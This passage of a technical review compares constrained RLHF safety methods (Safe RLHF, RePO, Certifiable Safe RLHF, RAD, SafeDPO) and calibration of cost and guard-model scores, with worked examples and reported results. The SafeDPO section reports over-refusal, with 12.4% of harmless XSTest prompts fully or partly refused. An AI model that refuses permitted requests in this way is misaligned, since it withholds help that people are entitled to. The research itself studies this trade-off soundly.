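The table includes all three cases. Selecting on reward alone gave an average cost of −3.50, so limits of −2 and −3 were slack. Between −3.5 and −4.5 the limit was binding, and each further quarter-point of tightening raised λ by more than the last. Tightening from −3.75 to −4 added 0.34 to λ, and going from −4.25 to −4.5 added almost 16. At λ = 17, one point of cost counts as much as 17 points of reward, so reward has little influence except between answers with nearly equal costs. The limit of −5 was unreachable.

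The average costs are mostly 0.12 to 0.15 below the limit, while the theory predicts no gap for a binding limit. A likely cause is that Chittepu and colleagues deliberately chose λ from the upper end of its estimated range. This would also explain why λ is 0.07 at a limit of −3.5, which the answers already narrowly met with λ = 0.

The table shows that the method meets whatever feasible limit it is given. The paper presents this as evidence that its choice of −4 was principled, but the table would support −3.75 or −4.25 equally well. It also warns developers that tightening the limit slightly near the floor greatly reduces reward. The floor depends on this setup, though. Training could make the model produce answers that rarely appeared among the 20 candidates, and then a lower average might be possible.

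Liu and colleagues give a rougher version of the same relation for models they actually trained. With the limit at 0, λ started at 0.5 and stabilised around 0.4. Without a constraint, the average cost on the test prompts was +12.45 and the average reward was 6.16. At λ = 0.4 the cost was −0.58 and the reward 4.26, and at λ = 1 they were −9.47 and 2.90. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 therefore lowered the average cost by 13 points, while raising it from 0.4 to 1 lowered it by only 9. The spread of the costs also shrank as λ grew, which fits the formula for the rate, although that spread includes differences between prompts as well as between answers to the same prompt.

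### Caps, step sizes and averaging

In practice, a training run may stop before λ reaches the value the threshold implies, or the settings may prevent λ from reaching it. The final average cost can then be above or below τ.

It is common to cap λ so that it can't grow without end, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* offers a way to choose the cap. Suppose a developer knows of a safe model, perhaps one that refuses a great deal, whose average cost is m points below the limit and whose overall score is Δ lower than that of the best model that meets the limit. Then the right λ is at most Δ/m, because at any larger λ the safe model would have a larger L than the best model. In the three-answer example with τ = −3, always refusing is 1 point under the limit and scores 1.03 less, so λ is at most 1.03, and its actual value is 0.70. The paper's algorithm caps λ at twice a known upper bound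 on Δ/m. In the experiments, the researchers set the cap to 10 because nobody knows Δ for a real language model.

If the cap on λ is too low, the limit becomes looser without warning. With τ = −3 and a cap of 0.5, the example model would end at an average cost of −2.15 and give the harmful answer 12% of the time instead of 4%. If the limit is infeasible, λ rises to the cap and stays there, so the penalty no longer depends on the threshold. Limits of −5 and −50 would then produce the same model. In both cases, a developer can see in the training log that λ is at its cap while the average cost is still above τ.

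The cap on λ matters less in Safe RLHF than the formula for π_λ suggests. Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ and split the penalty for drifting equally between reward and cost, so λ doesn't change the penalty's strength relative to the divided score. Raising λ from 10 to 20 therefore increases the weight on cost only from 91% to 95%.

The final value of λ depends on its starting value and its learning rate α. Safe RLHF started λ at 1 in the first and third rounds and at 0.5 in the second, with α = 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. If α is too low, λ may still be rising when training ends, and the model will exceed the limit. If λ starts too high and declines slowly, the model can end up more cautious than the limit requires. A high α makes λ overshoot and the average cost swing around τ, so the result depends on when the run ends.

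Two papers avoid relying on the last model. Liu and colleagues train a model for each successive λ and keep the one with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is within the limit. The algorithm in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* picks at random among the models from all K training rounds. The paper proves that, apart from errors due to limited data, the amount by which the output exceeds the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. Because the output is picked at random, the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular model, including the final one, is within the limit.

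Averaging over recent answers adds a delay. Suppose the window covers eight batches, the limit is −3, and the average cost jumps from −3 to +1 and stays there. After one batch the moving average is −2.5, so λ is updated for a violation of 0.5 when the true violation is 4. The update reflects the full violation only after eight batches. The delay also keeps λ rising for a while after the model has come back under the limit.

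Shortening the window reduces the delay but makes the average noisier. If costs have a spread of 15 points, in the middle of the range Liu and colleagues measured, an average over 16 answers is typically off by almost 4 points, and an average over 128 answers by about 1.3. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 answers (four for each of 1,000 prompts), which reduces the error to between 0.2 and 0.5. This was practical because they updated λ only once per round of training. A method that updates λ at every step has noise about as large as the differences between the thresholds it might use.

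The experiments in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* probably suffered from this. The version that adjusts λ ran for only 20 steps, with a window of 128 and a learning rate for λ of 0.5. The multiplier first rose and then fell, as it should. The researchers tried four limits and then scored the resulting models:

| Limit τ | Average cost afterwards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
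| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Each looser limit gave higher cost and higher reward, as expected, but the differences are too large to be easily believed as an effect of the threshold. Training used one of the Peking University group's cost models and scoring used another, which could explain why the average costs don't match the limits. It doesn't explain why moving the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average reward by 5.7 points. With λ near 2, this change in the limit alters λ by about half a percent per step. Chance differences between short runs are a more likely explanation, but the paper doesn't report the repeated runs needed to check this.

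Even if λ converges perfectly, it controls the average cost only under training conditions. Its updates use only the cost model's scores, so a cost model that scores harm too low also keeps λ too low. The average also depends on how answers are sampled. Dai and colleagues sampled training answers at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, but plotted the finished models' costs for answers built by choosing the most likely word at each step. A model can meet a limit of −3 with the first method and have a different average with the second.

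## What a limit on average cost lets through

Even with an accurate cost model, harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If seven of a model's ten answers have a cost of −4 and three have a cost of +8, the average is (7 × (−4) + 3 × 8)/10 = −0.4. The model therefore meets a limit of τ = 0 on average cost even though 30% of its answers are harmful. A threshold of 0 on each single answer would forbid those three.

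### Why lowering the threshold is an indirect remedy

Lowering the limit τ reduces the share of harmful answers it allows, as long as the cost scores don't change. If harmless answers score −4 and harmful ones +8, a harmful share of p gives an average cost of −4 + 12p. A limit of 0 then allows a harmful share of up to 33%, a limit of −1 allows up to 25%, and a limit of −3 allows up to 8%.

But training can also change the scores. Starting from the ten answers, it could push the seven harmless ones from −4 to −7, perhaps by turning polite deflections into emphatic refusals. Or it could make the three harmful answers less blatant, so that they score +1 instead of +8. Either change lowers the average to −2.5 and leaves the harmful share at 30%. Each point of cost removed raises the training score R − λC by the same amount, so moving an answer from −4 to −5 raises it as much as moving one from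 +0.5 to −0.5, even though only the second move makes a harmful answer harmless.

The same threshold therefore allows very different harmful shares, depending on how the scores are spread:

| Harmless answers score | Harmful answers score | Largest harmful share at τ = 0 | Largest harmful share at τ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +8 | 33% | 8% |
| −4 | +1 | 80% | 20% |
| −12 | +8 | 60% | 45% |
| −12 | +1 | 92% | 69% |

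Scores around −12 are plausible, since Liu and colleagues measured an average close to that for a Safe RLHF model. A stricter limit can even reject the less harmful of two models and accept the other. With a limit of −3, a model that always scores −2 fails even though it never gives a harmful answer, while a model that scores −9 on seven answers in ten and +8 on the other three passes with an average of −3.9.

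### Safety compensation

A limit on average cost can let harmful answers through, because the low costs of harmless answers offset the high costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, the answers to two prompts cost −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model is "expected safe", but it isn't "critically safe", which would require every answer to cost 0 or less.

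They also produced the problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. When they trained it further under a limit on average cost, the number of harmful answers in each batch stayed high. This is the slack case from the previous section, so training did not penalize the harmful answers.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with a rectified cost:

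{C}⁺ = max(C, 0)

Rectified cost counts every harmless answer as 0, however low its score, and leaves the scores of harmful answers unchanged. The ten answers have an average rectified cost of (3 × 8)/10 = 2.4, and lowering the harmless answers' scores to −7 or −70 doesn't change it. The average reaches 0 only when no answer scores above 0, so limiting it to 0 is the same as the strict per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up.

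This changes how λ behaves. The usual theory of Lagrange multipliers requires some model to be strictly below the limit, and no model can have an average rectified cost below 0. RePO's λ is therefore a penalty that can only go up:

λ_new = min(λ + α · average of {C}⁺, λ_max)

Each training step works as follows:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
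2. The algorithm splits the batch into answers with C ≤ 0 and answers with C > 0.
3. For the harmless answers, it updates the language model to increase reward only.
4. For the harmful answers, it uses reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ.
5. It raises λ in proportion to the average rectified cost of the batch.

Training gives no credit for making a harmless answer more harmless, so it doesn't push the language model to make an already acceptable answer less helpful to lower its cost score.

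Peng and colleagues trained two models on the Peking University group's safety data, using that group's released reward and cost models. The next table gives their results on test prompts. The first three columns of figures come from the released models, and the last comes from GPT-4 on a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model | Change in reward | Average cost | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
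|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

A model can have a low average cost and still give many harmful answers. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost almost 7 points below 0, but the same cost model scores 23% of its answers as harmful. RePO cut that to under 9% and slightly raised reward. The Llama comparison is fairer than the Alpaca one because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama models themselves. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model released by the Peking University group, so other differences in training could matter.

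RePO removes the choice of τ, since the limit is 0 for each answer. The developer still has to choose λ_max, the step size α and the relative weight of the reward and cost updates. The results show a gain in safety with no loss of helpfulness, but the main comparison uses a single Safe RLHF model in each case. It therefore doesn't show whether Safe RLHF with a lower τ would have produced as few harmful answers, or how much reward it would have lost.

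### A fixed penalty on the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a rectifier but applies it after averaging:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0)

Here d is the cost threshold, and λ stays fixed during training. With d = 0, the ten answers' average cost of −0.4 is below the limit, so the penalty is 0. RePO's rectified cost for the same answers was 2.4. This version averages the costs before rectifying them, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

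The paper acknowledges that its objective enforces safety only in expectation, because a limit on every response would make optimization brittle. That reason is fair, but it is in tension with the paper's criticism of Lagrangian methods for lacking the per-instance guarantees that jailbreak prompts call for. Safe answers can offset harmful ones less here than in Safe RLHF, because this cost model returns a probability of harm between 0 and 1, so no answer can score below 0. If the average cost is at most 0.1, at most 20% of answers can score 0.5 or higher.

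The rectified penalty mainly makes λ easier to choose. In the earlier example, with a refusal (reward 0, cost −4), a careful answer (reward 1, cost −1) and a harmful answer (reward 2, cost 3), a limit of −1 implied a λ of 0.33. With an ordinary fixed weight, a developer has to find that value. A weight of 1 would lower the average cost to −3.6, and the model would refuse 88% of the time. The rectified penalty is zero once the average cost falls to −1, so any weight above 0.33 gives the same model. A smaller weight would still leave the average cost above the limit, at 0 for a weight of 0.2.

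The paper's guarantee assumes that no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and that λ is at least R_max/ε. The best model under the penalized objective then has an average cost of at most d + ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best model within the limit. A model within the limit incurs no penalty, so a model that exceeds it can score higher only if its extra reward is greater than λ times the violation. The bound on rewards therefore also limits the violation. If rewards can be negative, two models' rewards can differ by as much as 2·R_max, and this argument bounds the violation by 2ε instead of ε.

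"Certifiable" is a strong word for this result. The result applies to the best possible model, which PPO may not find, and it leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which the researchers add in training. They also chose a fixed, moderate λ by trying several values, rather than setting it from R_max. A developer who uses the method has to choose both d and λ, then measure the average cost afterwards, as with any other method.

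In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred its answers to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness in 677 cases and preferred Safe RLHF's in 455. For helpfulness, the count was 602 to 503. Helpfulness did not fall overall, but the researchers had replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The advantage in harmlessness was much smaller against SACPO, which applies an average limit without reinforcement learning, with 554 wins to 509.

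### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAD, which compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's, instead of using only the average. For example, if ten answers from each model are sorted from lowest to highest cost, the new model is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance when its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position. Under this rule, very mild answers at one end can't make up for worse answers at the other.

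Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a looser condition:

average over positions of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ

κ is the required amount of improvement. The formula counts positions where the new model is better and ignores positions where it is worse. Suppose the reference model gives seven answers at −4 and three at +8, and the new model gives seven at −19 and three at +12. The improvement is (7 × 15)/10 = 10.5, which satisfies κ = 10, although the harmful answers have become more harmful. The plain average falls by only 9.3, so a limit on the average set 10 points below the reference model would have rejected this model.

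This holds in general when all positions count equally. The paper proves that the improvements minus the deteriorations equal the fall in average cost. The improvements alone are therefore at least as large as that fall, so any model that meets the average limit also meets RAD's condition. Chittepu and colleagues note that the condition alone doesn't guarantee dominance, but say that the deteriorations typically approach zero near the end of training.

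RAD is more useful when positions get different weights. With a weighting called CVaR at 0.9, only the most costly tenth of answers counts, so the improvement has to come from those answers. Other weightings count every position but give more weight to costly answers.

Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with three runs each. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10, since the reference model's average cost was about 0. The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's answers as safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The figure was 92% for RAD with equal weights and 88% for a variant based on costs near the 90th percentile, though both varied widely between runs. The other five weightings reached 94% to 97%. The gains over Safe RLHF came from the variants that emphasize costly answers, which fits the algebra above.

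The CVaR variant had the highest safe share, 97%. It gave fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, even though it lowered the average cost relative to the reference model by about 8% less. A developer who compared the two models on average cost alone would have picked the less safe one.

The cost model in these experiments learned only from rankings, so its zero point is uncertain, and so are the shares of answers counted as safe. A check with GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, gives weaker support. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR variant's answer was less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The variant with exponentially rising weights did better, at 28.0% less harmful and 19.9% more harmful. Equal weights did slightly worse than Safe RLHF, at 38.0% less harmful and 39.8% more harmful.

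RAD requires the developer to make more choices than Safe RLHF does. κ replaces τ and depends on the scale of the cost model in the same way, but the developer also has to pick a weighting and a reference model. A model that improves on a very harmful reference model by 10 points could still be harmful. The learned reward model rated three variants as less helpful than Safe RLHF, including CVaR, which had the most safe answers. It rated the other four about level with Safe RLHF.

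### Ruling out harmful answers by label

*SafeDPO*, from LG AI Research (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has no numeric limit. It returns to the strict constraint and enforces it by setting the reward of every harmful answer to minus infinity. The formula for the best model under a drift penalty then gives harmful answers a probability of exactly 0 and divides all the probability among the harmless ones according to their reward.

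In the three-answer example, again with β = 1, the strict rule gives 27% refusals, 73% careful answers and no harmful ones, with an average cost of −1.8. Limiting the average cost to −1.8 instead gives 49% refusals, 35% careful answers and 16% harmful ones. At the same average cost, the strict rule produces fewer refusals and no harmful answers, but it moves the model much further from the reference model.

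Nobody can give a computer a reward of minus infinity for every harmful text, so Kim and colleagues get the same effect by editing the training data. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Each pair in their data has a helpfulness ranking and a safety label for each answer, and they apply three rules:

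- If the more helpful answer is safe, they keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is harmful and the other is safe, they swap the two, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one.
- If both answers are harmful, they discard the pair.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier presented a version without the third rule. That version kept pairs of harmful answers in their original order and so trained the model to favor the more helpful one. Adding the rule affects a lot of data, since both answers were harmful in 44% of the pairs from Safe RLHF's first round of collection.

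The proof that the edited data lead to the strict solution assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe answers at least a minimum probability. Kim and colleagues call this mild, since a refusal always counts as safe. The method also has an optional margin, Δ, that widens the probability gap training aims for between a safe and a harmful answer. No value of Δ stands for an acceptable amount of harm, so it isn't a threshold. In theory Δ doesn't change the best model, because the gap there is already infinite. *BSO* (2026) criticizes the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. In practice, values from 0 to 20 gave similarly high safety, while a value of 50 reduced helpfulness.

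Kim and colleagues asked five annotators to rate answers to 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. The reference model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so both methods substantially reduced helpfulness on these questions, many of which were requests for something harmful.

The methods differed more on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers, while Safe RLHF gave harmful answers to 15.5% of the harmful prompts. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, against 3.2% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO therefore gave 31 fewer harmful answers and fully or partly refused 23 more harmless prompts. Whether that is a good trade depends on how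 bad the 31 answers were, which the labels don't record. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, which seems plausible, since a model trained never to give harmful answers may also refuse prompts that only look harmful.

### The case for averages

Most methods still limit the average cost for practical reasons. A developer can estimate an average cost fairly well from 1,000 answers, but no sample can confirm that a model never gives a harmful answer. Even if none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.3%. With a limit on the average, λ can also settle at a value during training, whereas RePO's penalty keeps rising until it reaches a cap or the harmful answers disappear.

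Other measures share these advantages. RePO's rectified cost is also an average, and so is the share of answers that are harmful, if each harmful answer counts as 1 and each harmless one as 0, so a developer could estimate either just as easily. Limiting the harmful share would give the language model no credit for making a harmful answer less harmful, which might slow training, but people would at least understand the limit.

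A better argument for averages is that a per-response rule depends on every score being right. Safe RLHF's cost models scored some responses wrongly, and the safety labels that SafeDPO uses instead are not fully reliable either, because annotators sometimes disagree. Under a per-response rule, training tries to eliminate harmless answers that are labeled harmful and encourages harmful answers that are labeled harmless. Under an average limit, a harmless answer that wrongly scores +0.5 adds only half a point to the total, so it may survive if it is helpful enough.

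Random errors also cancel in a plain average but not in a rectified one. Suppose an answer's true cost is −1, and the cost model is off by 2 points, equally often in each direction. The scores are then +1 and −3, which average to the correct −1. The rectified scores are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so RePO penalizes a harmless answer. It would also penalize other harmless answers near the boundary, and the language model would learn to avoid them, much as a model under a strict rule does.

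Judging by the published results, this argument explains SafeDPO's extra refusals better than it explains the performance of RePO, which beat Safe RLHF on both safety and reward despite using a noisy cost model. Averaging also protects only against errors that fall on both sides of the true cost, not against a cost model that scores every answer too low.

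## Calibrating cost scores so that the budget means a harm rate

A cost model can rank answers perfectly and still make the threshold meaningless. If the model was trained only on rankings, its zero point is arbitrary, so every score can be off by the same amount. This error cancels when training compares answers to one prompt, but it shifts the average cost that determines whether λ rises or falls.

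### Order and level

Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the AUROC is 1, the maximum, and the average score is 0.5, which happens to equal the share of harmful answers. Cubing every score preserves the order, so the AUROC is still 1, but the average falls to about 0.25. With a limit of 0.3, λ would rise under the original scores and fall under the cubed ones, even though the answers are the same.

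Real systems can also rank answers well but score them at the wrong level. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or answers for harm. On answers from the Peking University group's data, the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma ranks slightly better than the 9-billion-parameter version (90.9 against 88.4 on a measure that covers every possible cut-off). But at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the smaller model's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, is 26, against 63 for the larger one. The smaller model also passes 97.5% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so its scores are probably too low overall.

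### From a cost to a probability

The classification term in Safe RLHF's loss makes σ(C) the predicted probability that an annotator would label an answer harmful. A cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. It is tempting to conclude that E[C] ≤ 0 means "at most half of the answers are harmful". That would be wrong even with a perfect cost model, because the constraint averages the costs before anyone converts them to probabilities:

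| Costs of the answers | Average cost | Expected harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% at +2, 20% at −8 | 0 | 70% |
| All at 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 80% at −2, 20% at +8 | 0 | 30% |
| All at −3 | −3 | 5% |
| Half at −10, half at +4 | −3 | 49% |

Converting each cost score to a probability before averaging solves this. The constraint becomes E[σ(C)] ≤ ε, so ε = 0.05 allows an expected harm rate of about 5%. The conversion also removes most of the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, since pushing a harmless answer from −4 down to −12 lowers its probability of harm by less than 0.02. But the sigmoid is just as flat at the top of the scale. Softening a very harmful answer from +8 to +4 also lowers the probability by less than 0.02, so training gets little signal for making bad answers less bad.

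### Measuring calibration error

A scorer is calibrated if, among all the answers it scores at 0.7, 70% really are harmful, and likewise at every other score. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software agents, uses this definition with "successful" in place of "harmful". The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the scored answers into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps:

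ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |average score in bin − observed rate in bin|

Suppose a scorer gives 60 answers a score of 0.1 and 40 answers a score of 0.7. People then label 12 of the first group harmful (20%) and 20 of the second (50%). The gaps between score and harm rate are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

A budget depends on a simpler number, the mean bias b, which is the scorer's average minus the true rate. Here the scorer's average is 0.34 and the true rate is 0.32, so the two errors nearly cancel and b is only +0.02. Suppose training then replaces the 40 risky answers with answers of the first kind. The scorer's average falls to 0.10 but the true rate is 0.20, so b is −0.10. A budget of 0.10 appears to be met exactly, but the true harm rate is twice that. A low mean bias on one set of answers is therefore weak evidence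 about another set. A low ECE is better evidence, provided each score still corresponds to the same harm rate.

Papers on guard models often compute ECE differently, comparing the model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. This version doesn't show whether the scores overstate or understate harm. A scorer that gives 0.02 to answers that are harmful 12% of the time has a gap of 0.10, and so does one that gives 0.98 to answers that are harmful 88% of the time. But the first understates harm, which makes the budget looser than intended, while the second overstates it, which makes the budget stricter.

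With that caveat, published guard models have errors about as large as the budgets an operator might want. *Safety Reconstructed* reports the lowest average ECE, 8.75 points, for LLaDA-Guard, the model it introduces. Qwen3Guard ranks best on average but has a substantially higher ECE and makes more mistakes at over 90% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a lower ECE of 4.3 points for a guard trained only on labels. Temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one fitted constant before the sigmoid, reduces it to 1.5 points. A guard that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves temperature scaling almost nothing to adjust.

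Temperature scaling can't move an answer across the 50% mark, so it can't correct a misplaced zero. It also doesn't always improve calibration. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied it to older guards on adversarial data. For judging responses, scaling cut Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8% but raised one Aegis Guard version's from 12.1% to 16.7%.

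Calibration studies of reward models are of limited use here because a cost budget depends on the level of the scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) measures whether predicted preferences between two answers hold at the predicted rate, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends this to rankings of several answers. Both depend on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to measuring level because it compares scores with absolute ratings of bad, normal or good. The expected calibration error was 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline and 10.6% and 5.2% for the paper's own models.

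### A budget of 10% on a small model

Han directly tested how a biased scorer affects a constraint. The experiment trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, on 120 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones that look risky. Two budgets of 0.10 were meant to limit real help to 10% of answers to harmful prompts and refusals to 10% of answers to benign prompts.

A scorer read each answer and returned three probabilities: that it helps with a harmful request (p_h), that it declines or deflects (p_r), and that it usefully addresses the request (p_f). On harmful prompts the base reward was 1 − p_h, and on benign ones it was 0.65·p_f + 0.35·(1 − p_r). Each budget had its own multiplier, with this update after every training step:

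λ_new = λ + 0.5 · (recent average probability − ε), kept between 0 and 10

Han used two scorers. One was Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The other was Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. Han read off the probability it gave each answer option, without any further training. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-Max, judged the finished models on 1,037 adversarial prompts but never supplied a reward. Most of these prompts came from different benchmarks than the harmful training prompts.

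The paper's main proposition gives the values at which λ can settle. Here h is the true rate of harm (or refusal), and h + b is the scorer's estimate of that rate.

- If λ rests between 0 and the cap, the update must be zero, so h + b = ε and the true rate is **ε − b**.
- If λ rests at 0, the update must be pushing it down or not at all, so h + b ≤ ε and the true rate is at most ε − b. The constraint is off.
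- If λ rests at the cap, the update must be pushing it up or not at all, so h + b ≥ ε and the true rate is at least ε − b. The cap now determines the penalty.

The proof is complete except that it ignores noise in the averages, and it does not involve ranking. If a developer sets ε = 0.10, the actual limit on the harm rate is 6% when the scorer overestimates that rate by 4 percentage points, and 14% when it underestimates it by 4.

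On benign training prompts, the open scorer's average refusal probability was 0.18, but the judge labeled only 2% of the answers as refusals, so b was +0.16. With a budget of 0.10, meeting the constraint would have required a refusal rate of −0.06. That is impossible, so λ for refusals had to keep rising. Each step added about 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04 to λ, which would come to 3.2 over the run's 80 steps. λ actually reached 2.8, and at that pace it would have hit the cap after about 286 steps.

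An unnecessary penalty on refusals pushes the model towards answering everything, which works against the harm budget. Han's raw budget therefore did little better than training with no budget.

### Distorting the level while keeping the order

A biased scorer could also be poor in other ways, so Han also deliberately distorted the probabilities from Jev, whose bias was small. Raising a probability to the power 0.3 inflates it (0.05 becomes 0.41), and cubing it deflates it (0.5 becomes 0.125). Both changes keep the answers in the same order. Han applied them only to the values used in the penalty and the λ update, and left the base reward unchanged.

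| Jev's probabilities | Average harm score on training answers | Final λ for harm / refusal | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3 | 0.46 | 10 / 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 / 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Refitted to labels | 0.25 | 1.84 / 0 | 5.8% |
| Cubed | 0.05 | 0 / 0 | 12.2% |

The held-out figures are averages over three runs and the multipliers come from one, but each setting reached the same state in every run. Inflated scores drove both multipliers to their cap. With cubed scores, the harm constraint became inactive, and the model was no safer than with no budget. The log of that run would have looked fine because the reported average was below the limit.

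The inflated scores gave a low harm rate, but only because a cap of 10 happened to produce a strong penalty.

Part of the improvement in the third row comes from an accidentally stricter target. The refitted scores averaged 0.25 on held-out labels where the judged rate was 0.21, so they were 4 points too high. By the proposition, the effective target for that run was about 6% harm, compared with about 13% for the unchanged Jev, whose scores were about 3 points too low.

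### Refitting the scores to labels

To correct the scores, Han collected labels for a few hundred training answers and fit an isotonic map, the best-fitting function from scores to harm rates that never decreases. Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and their labels are harmless, harmful, harmless and harmful. The labels at 0.3 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, so the fit pools them and gives both 0.5. The mapped scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2, the number of harmful answers. These totals always match on the data used for the fit, so the map has no mean bias there. Fitting on 200 labels per question reduced the open scorer's bias to about 0.01 on other labels from the same run.

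The map flattens some distinctions, as with the two middle answers above. That would hurt the comparison between answers to the same prompt, so Han kept the raw scores in the base reward and used mapped scores only in the penalty and the λ update. Using mapped Jev scores everywhere gave 7.0% harm, compared with 5.7% for this split, in one run of each.

*SWE-RM* argues for calibrating the reward too. If a reward model's error varies with its score, the error multiplies the policy gradient and biases the update in expectation. Han's results don't refute this, since they concern a step-shaped map on a small set of labels. However, a smooth map also did somewhat worse when used everywhere (8.7%) than when used only for the budget (7.6%).

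With the open scorer, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Held-out harm | Refusals of 100 benign queries | Final λ for harm / refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% | none |
| Budgets of 0.10, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 / 2.42 |
| Budgets of 0.10, mapped scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 / 0 |

Mapping the scores removed the unnecessary penalty on refusals and reduced harm in every run. The gain was larger on HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, which Han did not use for training or fitting. The harm rate there was 28.9% with no budget, 23.6% with raw scores and 12.8% with mapped scores.

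In a single run with a slightly different algorithm, Han left the scores alone and raised the refusal budget by the known bias, from 0.10 to 0.26. The refusal multiplier stayed at 0 as intended, but harm was 9.5%, against 7.1% with mapped scores. One reason is that the scorer also misestimated harm probabilities, which were 0.24 too low early in training. Mapping only the refusal scores gave 8.1% harm, and mapping only the harm scores gave 8.7%.

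I̶t would be too generous to say that the calibrated budget delivered a 10% harm rate.

In the one run where Han had every training answer labeled, the harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%. It would have been 10% if λ had settled, so λ had overshot. With a gap of 7 points, λ falls by only about 0.035 per step, so it would have needed over 50 more steps to get from 2 to 0. The budget determined the direction and roughly the strength of the pressure, but 80 steps were too few for it to determine the harm rate.

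The measured harm rate also depends on who labels the answers. The labels came from Qwen3.8-Max, the same model that judged the results. When a human annotator labeled 200 answers, the estimated harm rate was 11.2%, against 9.9% for the judge, so 10% by this judge is probably a little over 11% by that person. A second judge that could see the images was much stricter, putting the mapped-score model from a single run at 12.6% harm, against 7.1% for the first judge. Mapping helped according to both judges, but only the first put harm below 10%. Refitting with labels from a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave 6.6% harm, against 6.1% with the original labels, so the method at least doesn't depend on one labeler.

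All of this rests on one preprint and small models. On an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the budget, the calibrated constraint correctly stayed off, while the constraint on raw scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. More importantly for Safe RLHF, both of Han's scorers return probabilities. The proposition holds on any scale, but the experiments did not fit a map to a cost model trained on preferences, whose scores run from about −20 to +20 and shift between rounds. The natural way to do this would be to fit a map from C to a harm rate on fresh labels and limit the average of the mapped scores.

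### When the multiplier cancels out

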